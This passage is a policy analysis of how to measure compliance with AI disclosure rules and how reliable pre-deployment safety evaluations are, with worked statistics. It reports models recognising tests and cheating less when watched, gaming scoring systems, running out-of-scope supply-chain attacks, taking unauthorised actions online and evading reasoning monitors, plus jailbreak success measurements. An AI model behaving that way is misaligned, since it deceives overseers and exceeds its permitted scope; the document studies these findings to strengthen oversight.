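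Inspecting a random sample of the companies that publish nothing makes it possible to estimate the compliance rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 400 employers publish an audit and 380 do not. An inspector with legal powers picks 38 of the 380 at random, examines how they hire and finds that 10 should have published. This suggests that about 100 of the 380 had a duty to publish. Adding the 20 that did publish gives 120 employers with a duty, for a compliance rate of 17%. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 26%, but that range is far more useful than the 5% to 100% that is possible without the sample.

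A cheaper remedy is to require every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a one-line statement of why it did not need one. An inspector could then check the statements, and any employer that lied would have done so on record.

Few companies develop frontier AI, but an assessor would still have trouble listing which of their models require disclosure. Under the rules Anthropic proposes, a developer would have to publish a system card for a generally available model that is "materially more capable" than its earlier ones, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The developer is the first to judge whether a model meets either condition. If it updates a model and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the change was immaterial or the developer ignored its duty. An inspector could check the developer's judgement if every release came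 with a short notice that gave the reason for not publishing a card.

Governments have trouble listing their own AI systems. A state Comptroller's report criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to self-report the AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools (City & State, 2026). The record could reflect better reporting or an increase in the number of tools agencies use.

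### When a second reader checks the same companies

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

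The 17 problems were potential breaches, not proven ones, and some companies may have had more than one. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. They also make clear that all 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison leaves out employers that published none. The comparison does show how much a compliance figure can depend on who reviews the companies. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper it used neither for these decisions.

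The department had relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline posing as complainants, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. So the low number of complaints was almost no evidence that employers were complying. The department still told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about.

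Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The department now has more staff for the work. In September 2026 it announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The next assessor should ask how many employers with no public disclosures the division has examined.

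Even a careful second reader can judge only what employers publish, and employers have reason to publish selectively. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that publishes a bad ratio could face a discrimination suit costing far more than the fine for not publishing. The published ratios are therefore probably better than those of hiring tools in general.

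The published ratio can also be misleading. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data on applicants' race and sex could often move a tool from one side of the 0.8 line to the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women advanced, a ratio of 0.84. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and 60 of them advanced. If all 200 were women, then 270 of 700 women advanced and the ratio drops to 0.77. This audit would pass a checklist that covers only whether the employer published a ratio. A better checklist would also cover how many applicants the auditor left out and whether their data could change the result.

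According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the rules let auditors exclude some historical data if they disclose the exclusion, and let them decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two audits can therefore both comply with the rules without being comparable.

### Scores for frontier developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also scored 13 companies that build AI models on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, energy use, risk tests and the handling of misuse. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group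 with an average of 36.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and some of the fall since then reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the researchers also rewrote the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, and much of that year's rise came from information first published in those reports. In 2025 the researchers gathered the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to cooperate with it. To find the true trend, someone would have to rescore the 2024 documents on the 2025 indicators.

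For an assessor interested in catastrophic harm, the total score also includes too many unrelated topics. Disclosing water use earns as much credit as disclosing whether safeguards work. IBM's score of 95 is little evidence of whether the developers of the most capable models report their dangers. The individual indicators are more useful. Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish risk tests but rarely in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Training compute was among the least disclosed topics. Because the state laws on frontier models apply only above a compute threshold, this makes it harder to count the developers they cover, which is the denominator of a compliance rate.

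*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights, the parameters needed to run a copy of a model. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had only signed in July 2024. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

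In that scheme, a zero means the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Several signatories also do little model development, so the commitment hardly applies to them. The 17% is therefore better evidence of how little the public can verify than of how badly companies protect their weights. The researchers also refined their criteria when scorers disagreed. This is sensible on a trial batch, but an assessor should then stop changing the criteria and rescore every company. A high score would not show that the commitment changed anything, because a company may have tested its models before it signed.

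Neither set of scores measures whether companies follow California's SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher, mainly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies, but these companies may have been more open before they signed. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a month after the index appeared, so the 2025 scores could serve as a baseline for it. An assessor would select the indicators that match the law's duties, such as those on risk tests and thresholds, and score later documents using the same indicator wording.

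### What a published report can leave out

Companies have legitimate reasons to redact a safety report, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. Anthropic would allow redactions for trade secrets, security, public safety and legal duties, as long as the developer notes the nature of each one. It also proposes that a reader of the public version of a risk report should reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all the developer's information.

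An assessor can test whether redactions hide something important by randomly assigning qualified readers to the public or the confidential version and asking both groups to estimate the same risk. If the median estimate is 1% among readers of the public version and 5% among readers of the confidential one, the redactions hide something important, even if they cover only two lines. Counting blacked-out passages would miss this. Anthropic proposes a simpler check, in which an outside evaluator reads the unredacted report and publishes a view on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. That check depends on one evaluator's judgement and independence. More readers would help, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial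 regulators already use.

Lateness is easier to measure, provided the assessor counts missing reports. Suppose a developer releases five models. Two system cards appear on the day of release, one is 3 days late, one is 20 days late, and one is still missing after 90 days. It is more honest to report that two of the five were on time and one is missing than to report only the average delay of about 6 days, which excludes the missing card.

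Whether a disclosure counts as on time also depends on the event that starts the deadline. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would have to publish a system card once a model goes on general release. A model that only selected partners can use might not appear in a public document until the next risk report, up to six months later. Incident reports would be due 15 days after the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to suspect one, so a developer with poor monitoring could take months to notice an incident and still report it on time. An assessor should record when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer reported it.

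A report can also mislead by giving only half of the test results. Developers can test a model without its safeguards, to see what it is able to do, or with them, to see what it will do for a user. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report both. At the time, OpenAI had done so for o1, but Anthropic had reported only results without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google only results with them for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a research agent, with a promise to publish its system card later. These models are now old, and the companies' practices may have changed.

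To show why both results matter, Bowen and colleagues gave four models a chemistry test relevant to weapons, then rewrote the questions as requests a weapon builder might make.

| Model | Correct answers on the chemistry test | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

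An assessor needs results both with and without safeguards to calculate expected harm. In the formula, the results without safeguards help to estimate how much the model adds to an attacker's chance of success, and the results with them help to estimate the attacker's chance of obtaining that capability. A reader who saw only the first column, which shows results without safeguards, would think o1 and GPT-4o equally dangerous. With only the second column, o1 would seem as safe as Gemini, although it would be more dangerous if a user got past its safeguards or a thief stole its weights.

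The experiment in the position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) was a demonstration, not a safety evaluation. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions harmless enough for the ordinary versions to answer. Making a weapon also takes much more than knowing chemistry. Because developers might worry about publishing exact scores for dangerous capabilities, the paper recommends requiring them to give approved government bodies the results from before and after mitigation, with only a minimum standard for what the public sees.

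### What disclosure can achieve before harm falls

Disclosure may be worth having even if nobody can show that it reduced harm, but an assessor should still be able to name someone who acted differently because of a report. Local Law 144 relied partly on job seekers to read the audits and avoid unfair tools, but this didn't work. The students in Wright and colleagues' study often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and none of the audits explained enough to help an applicant decide.

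Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools because of New York City's law, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unknown whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish how biased their human recruiters are. To find out, an assessor would have to compare whom these employers hired before and after they dropped the tools.

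The audits were more useful to people with time and expertise. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union found the published audits and listed the companies behind them. The city chose the 32 companies it reviewed from those lists, and the Comptroller's staff then checked the city's work and got it to promise better reviews. For AI developers, an assessor can look for similar evidence that people used a disclosure, such as a company correcting its system card after outsiders found a mistake, a hospital declining to buy a model because of its published test results, or a regulator opening an investigation after reading a report. Each of these actions leaves a dated document, so the assessor can check whether the disclosure came before the action.

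## How to test whether pre-deployment evaluations catch dangerous models

Pre-deployment evaluations can miss dangerous models. An assessor can estimate how likely a model that passes is to be safe, using the method doctors use to interpret a negative screening test. The method requires three numbers: the share of dangerous models the evaluation catches (its sensitivity), the share of safe models it passes (its specificity), and the share of all tested models that are dangerous (the base rate).

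### The arithmetic of a pass

In a hypothetical case, evaluators test 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous. They catch 80% of the dangerous models and pass 90% of the safe ones.

| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe models | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

A model that passes has a 2.4% chance (20 ÷ 830) of being dangerous, about three-quarters lower than the 10% chance before the evaluation. A model that the evaluators stop is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous, so its developer has a fair reason to ask for a second test.

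Suppose models behave better when they notice they are being tested, so the evaluators catch only 40% of the dangerous ones. Sixty dangerous models then pass along with the 810 safe ones, and the probability that a passing model is dangerous rises to 60 ÷ 870, or 6.9%. The evaluators would also stop 130 models instead of 170, so a regulator who watched only the pass rate would think models had become safer.

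With a base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity c, the general formula is:

**chance that a passing model is dangerous = b(1 − s) ÷ [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)c]**

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the tests. If 30% of models were dangerous, 8.7% of those that passed the better evaluation would be dangerous, compared with 22% for the weaker one. Sensitivity is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because nobody has a list of the dangerous models that passed.

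The calculation also needs a cut-off between "dangerous" and "safe", fixed before the test, because otherwise a developer can always decide that the latest score is too low to count as dangerous. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 for biological risk, graders estimated that expert teams using the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic never made clear what score would have crossed the threshold.

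### What a clean result proves

Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. When a test finds no harmful answers, statistics can still give an upper bound on how often the model produces them. If a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of requests, the chance that n independent requests produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%.

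If none of n representative prompts produces a harmful answer, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut called the rule of three. For 520 prompts, this gives 0.58%, or about 5,800 harmful answers per million prompts (the exact formula gives 0.57%). The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out thousands of harmful answers per million. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and at a rate of 0.57%, someone who made 500 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

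| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts produce none | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | About 30,000 |

A test of 520 prompts would almost certainly expose a model that gives one harmful answer in a hundred, but a model that gives one in ten thousand would nearly always pass.

### Weighing a clean result against one failure

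In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that whether a failure deserves more weight than a clean result depends on how common the harm is. The paper compares the hypothesis that the model produces harmful answers at an elevated rate with the hypothesis that it does so at an acceptable rate half as high. For each result, Kaur divides its probability under the elevated rate by its probability under the acceptable one. An assessor then multiplies the prior odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio.

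The next table applies the method to 520 prompts, for an assessor who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely.

| Elevated rate | Probability that the rate is elevated, after a clean result | The same, after one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.2% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

When the elevated rate is 0.1% or lower, one failure moves the assessor further from 50% than a clean result does. Above about 0.13%, the clean result is the stronger evidence. The paper's abstract describes this as a clean sheet "outweighing a single reproduced failure", which is easy to misread because both results can reassure the assessor. In the top row, a model with the elevated rate would have produced about five harmful answers, so a single one suggests the lower rate. Kaur acknowledges that a lone failure stops counting against the model at twice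 the crossover rate. With 520 prompts, the elevated rate must therefore be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a clean result to outweigh a failure that still points to danger.

The crossover also depends on Kaur's assumption that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. If it were a tenth, the crossover would move to about 0.25%, and one very rare failure could multiply the odds of danger by nearly ten instead of at most two. A regulator with a strict standard should therefore give a failure more weight than Kaur's main figures imply.

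Kaur's calculation treats prompts as independent, but test writers often produce them by rewording a few templates. Kaur offers a correction for this as a first approximation. If the prompts come in families of ten and results within each family correlate weakly (a coefficient of 0.1), 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.1%. With families of 25, it reaches about 2%.

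The prompts must also resemble real requests, because finding no failures in a test puts no upper bound on the failure rate for kinds of requests the evaluators left out. Kaur compared two popular test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. By one measure of wording, prompts within the test sets were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But most of the real queries were not attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

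For a harm that would be catastrophic even once, the first question is whether the model can cause it at all. If testers reproduce one working example, they have shown that it can. Hundreds of random prompts that produce no example are very weak evidence that it can't.

More prompts help only up to a point. Kaur calculates that a regulator who considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, would need 914 clean prompts if the elevated rate of harmful responses is 1%, and 92,096 if it is 0.01%. A test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones is more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of attackers gets harmful help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign by that team would provide about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as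 one trial, however many prompts it includes. If the team succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its result would provide no information about whether a model is dangerous.

To learn how often a procedure detects danger, evaluators need a positive control, a model they already know to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect them.

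### Estimating the dangers that evaluators missed

A second team can repeat the tests without seeing the first team's findings, and the overlap helps to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 ways past a model's safeguards and the second finds 10, including six of the first team's. The second team found half of the first team's 12, so it probably found about half of all that exist, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four. Teams that use the same methods will find the same easy flaws, which makes this estimate too low, so the assessor should choose teams with different skills.

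A second team can also miss a danger if it stops testing too early. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers at CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After further work, its testers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time.

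The teams must also test the same model. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate referred to a different internal model, not Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic found had not crossed its threshold for automated research. thezvi argues that the two findings are hard to reconcile, but because they concern different models, the disagreement does not show that Anthropic's evaluation missed a danger.

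Evaluators can also retest a model after its release with better tools, larger budgets and more time, which is called stronger elicitation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model completed between 20% and 80% of a set of 89 programming tasks, depending on the software around it. If the developer's evaluators had used the weakest software, they would have reported a quarter of the success rate that somebody else could get. The assessor should therefore record the tools, time and money behind each result. A later success counts as a missed danger only if the original evaluators put the model below a threshold that it later crosses.

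The most direct way to estimate sensitivity is to plant a flaw in a model and count how many evaluators find it. In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts and had no access to its weights or training data. The detection rate was 75%, but with so few teams the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams also studied the same model, so the game provides little information about how often evaluators would find other kinds of flaw.

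A regulator could run a larger version. Someone other than the evaluators would prepare 20 models with planted flaws and 20 without, then give them to the evaluators in random order. If the evaluators caught 16 of the 20 flawed models, their sensitivity would be 80%, with a plausible range of 56% to 94%. In the invented case at the start, that range would put the chance that a passing model is dangerous between 0.7% and 5.2%. The test needs the 20 models without flaws because evaluators could otherwise score 100% by flagging everything.

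The planted flaws should vary. One might appear only in tasks that take several hours, and another might disappear whenever a prompt looks like a test. Researchers usually add such flaws with a short period of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than months of ordinary training would, so the assessor should treat the measured sensitivity as a likely overestimate.

Checking evaluators' predictions takes fewer resources. Before release, evaluators write down what they expect the model to do, with probabilities and dates, and the assessor later compares these with incidents and monitoring records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's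 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model did so in all 12 attempts. One wrong forecast doesn't show that AISI forecasts badly, but if a dozen forecasts all underestimated models, that would be a reason to adjust the next one upwards.

Evaluators can also build new tests from incidents. OpenAI found that when it improved a model's results on evaluations built from real failures, the model behaved more safely in use. This is the developer's own account, and the method works best for failures that resemble earlier ones.

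### Models that notice the test

Each generation of models gets better at recognising tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), which reports on OpenAI's own account of how it measures alignment. Models detect artificial data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so a new generation may recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to the previous one. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their American rivals within a few months.

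A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to an assessor only if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for reporting how often this happened but saying little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

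In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a programming task with an opportunity to cheat, then added one sentence telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's could cause an evaluation to miss the cheating. At a 34% rate, 20 runs would almost always include at least one case of cheating, but at 7% there is a 23% chance that they would include none. Fable 5.2's cheating rate when it doesn't suspect a test may be higher than 34%, since it could have suspected one without being told.

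Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. In November 2026 two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how well six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones. Their performance in the test seems to have depended heavily on what they thought it was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warning, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a malicious instruction that they should resist. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

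Assessors therefore cannot correct for this by subtracting a standard amount from every score. Evaluators should run the same task with and without an obvious sign that it is a test, compare both with anonymised real use where they can, and publish the size and direction of each difference. More realistic tests are harder to recognise, but they carry their own risks. In 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge, agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet.

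Awareness also complicates the best-known test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. In September, AISI placed Astra in a simulated security exercise and recorded whether it attacked software outside its assigned scope. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

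AISI called simulation awareness the main limitation of this result. Astra may have attacked because it thought the targets were fake, or it may have behaved better than it would outside the test. The test's use of automated replies also raised the figure. Astra often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, whereas a human supervisor could have refused. Even so, Astra occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

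OpenAI, by contrast, reported that its own tests found Astra less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In one simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both findings could be correct, because a model can behave better in most office work and worse in a hacking exercise. Nobody should therefore certify Astra as "better aligned than Sol" without naming the tasks.

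Similar tests give different results for other models. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI safety, found that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 exploited gaps in the scoring system 4.1% of the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. The same model cheated about 30% of the time on a benchmark that peralice helped to build, so its measured cheating rate depends on the test.

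### The model and the deployed system

AISI turned off Astra's classifiers, so the 29.2% applies to the model alone, not to the product OpenAI sells. An assessor needs to test several configurations because testing each one answers a different question.

| What evaluators test | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| The model without safeguards, with skilled testers and good tools | What a thief could do with it, or a user who gets past the safeguards |
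| The product as sold | What an ordinary customer or an outside attacker can get from it |
| The product with a customer's own tools and permissions | What an agent could do inside that customer's business |
| The model as the developer's staff use it | What could go wrong before release |

A dangerous result in the first row does not have to stop a release if the second row is good enough. After concluding that Astra met its "critical" threshold for cyber capability, OpenAI set out the safeguards that such a model would need. Because the developer then depends on those safeguards, they need their own tests. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way past one model's safety rules, compared with minutes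 for the previous generation. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Hours of expert effort are a useful measure because they directly affect an attacker's chance of obtaining the capability.

The surrounding system can also make a weak model dangerous. Riegler and colleagues built a vulnerability-finding pipeline around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. The pipeline included hand-written search rules, a library of known attacks and a program that checks for crashes. It found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a piece of software. Without those additions, the model produced no confirmed crashes and pointed to the right line of code for only two of the flaws. Testing the model alone would have missed the danger, and testing only the pipeline would have credited the model with skill that came mostly from the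 additions. Riegler and colleagues conclude that whoever builds the surrounding system should have a duty to assess it.

They also describe a case in which confusing the two had consequences. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone. As Anthropic understood it, the government acted because of a trick that got a model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after CAISI had tested the safeguards. Measuring how much the trick added to what other models could already do would have addressed the dispute more directly.

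A single score can depend on many test conditions, as it did in AISI's Zero Energy test. The safeguards were off, the network had no human defenders, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). All of this made the task easier, but AISI expected that a human guide or a bigger budget would have improved the results. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over this network from that starting point, but they do not measure how likely a criminal with the public version would be to break into a hospital.

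### Successful attacks and usable harm

When testers report that 40% of attacks on a model "succeeded", they may mean that the model answered, that an automated judge rated the answer harmful, or that a criminal could have used the answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such attack success rates count as measurements of safety. According to Kaur's summary, researchers rarely meet the conditions for comparing these rates between systems.

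Riegler and colleagues showed how misleading attack success rates can be. They launched 225 automated attacks on each of two models, asking for explosives instructions, a phishing email and help breaking into a computer. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded. One researcher then read every response it had counted as a success and kept only those with specific, usable steps.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
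|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the AI judge counted as successful | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Attacks that produced verified usable harm | 45.8% | 0% |

The judge had often mistaken Claude's well-structured refusals for compliance. Different judges also graded the two models, so the first row does not allow a fair comparison. A regulator who relied on that row would have thought Claude two-thirds as dangerous as GPT-4o.

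The second row also has weaknesses. A single person read each response once and kept no record of individual decisions. Two automated graders using published criteria put GPT-4o at 43% and 44%, close to the human figure, but put Claude at 12% and 5%, partly because they gave credit for partial compliance. Zero in 225 also leaves an upper bound of about 1.3% even if the attacks were independent. They weren't, because the attacking program kept its best attacks and varied them. Both models are old, so the experiment is evidence about measurement methods, not today's products.

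Assessors do better to write down what would count as a usable response, then have at least two experts judge each response without knowing which model produced it. The responses they judge should include a sample of those that the automated judge scored as failures. Assessors should also check whether a search engine or an older model provides the same help. A beginner may be unable to follow even an accurate recipe, and only trials with people can measure this.

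The opposite mistake happens in tests of skill. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Evaluators who count those runs as ordinary successes may overstate the model's hacking skill, but if they discard the runs, they lose evidence that the model breaks rules.

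### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate describes the version that the evaluators tested. An update should void the certificate if it could plausibly reverse one of the certificate's findings and the developer has not shown that the finding still holds.

Even a small version update can change how safely a model behaves. OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about three months and found that the new models had become easier to trick into breaking their rules. It adjusted how they handled high-risk requests, but this only partly fixed the problem, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. A certificate for GPT-6 Astra would have been out of date on all three points. At that pace, the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits could easily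 fall several versions behind.

Which tests to repeat should depend on what changed, because repeating every test after every change would be expensive and could discourage developers from fixing problems quickly.

| Event | What should happen to the certificate |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | It lapses unless a repeat of the main tests shows no material change |
| The developer loosens refusals, classifiers or monitoring | The finding on safeguards lapses until evaluators have tested the new version |
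| The developer tightens safeguards to fix a flaw | It stays in force, with new tests soon after release |
| The product gains tools, internet access or longer running time | The findings on the deployed system lapse |
| Outsiders reproduce a failure that the certificate ruled out | The regulator suspends the affected finding at once |
| A fixed period passes without any change | Evaluators try again with current methods |

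A claim of "no material change" needs a numerical threshold for what counts as material and a test large enough to detect a change of that size. By Kaur's calculation, evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate. With 520 prompts per version, the chance is 23%, so a developer that found no significant difference would have learned very little about whether the update had doubled the harm rate.

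The table includes the last row because a model can become more dangerous without changing, as people build better tools for it, find new ways past its safeguards and learn what it can do. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget.

Each certificate could also list the assumptions it rests on. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish and defend three in particular: that evaluators considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the test task could not do the real one, and that the testers drew out everything the model can do. With that list, a regulator could tell which certificates a new discovery affects. For example, if a model failed AISI's simulated attack but later broke into a real company,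 every certificate that relied on the same simulation would need review, whichever developer held it.

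## How to check the auditors and evaluators

Even a good test is of little use if the people who run it have a reason to be lenient. In most audit markets, the company under review chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract more clients. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which AI developers look for the evaluator who will ask the least of them and judge them most generously.

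NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between outside evaluators and the companies they assess. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from a developer needs that developer's permission to see unreleased models, and the developer could refuse next time.

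### Why a high pass rate proves little

Suppose two auditors each have 100 clients and publish a 95% pass rate. The first has five dangerous clients and fails all five. The second has 40, fails five and passes the other 35. If somebody re-tested a random 30 of each auditor's passes, they would expect to find no wrong passes from the first auditor and about 11 from the second.

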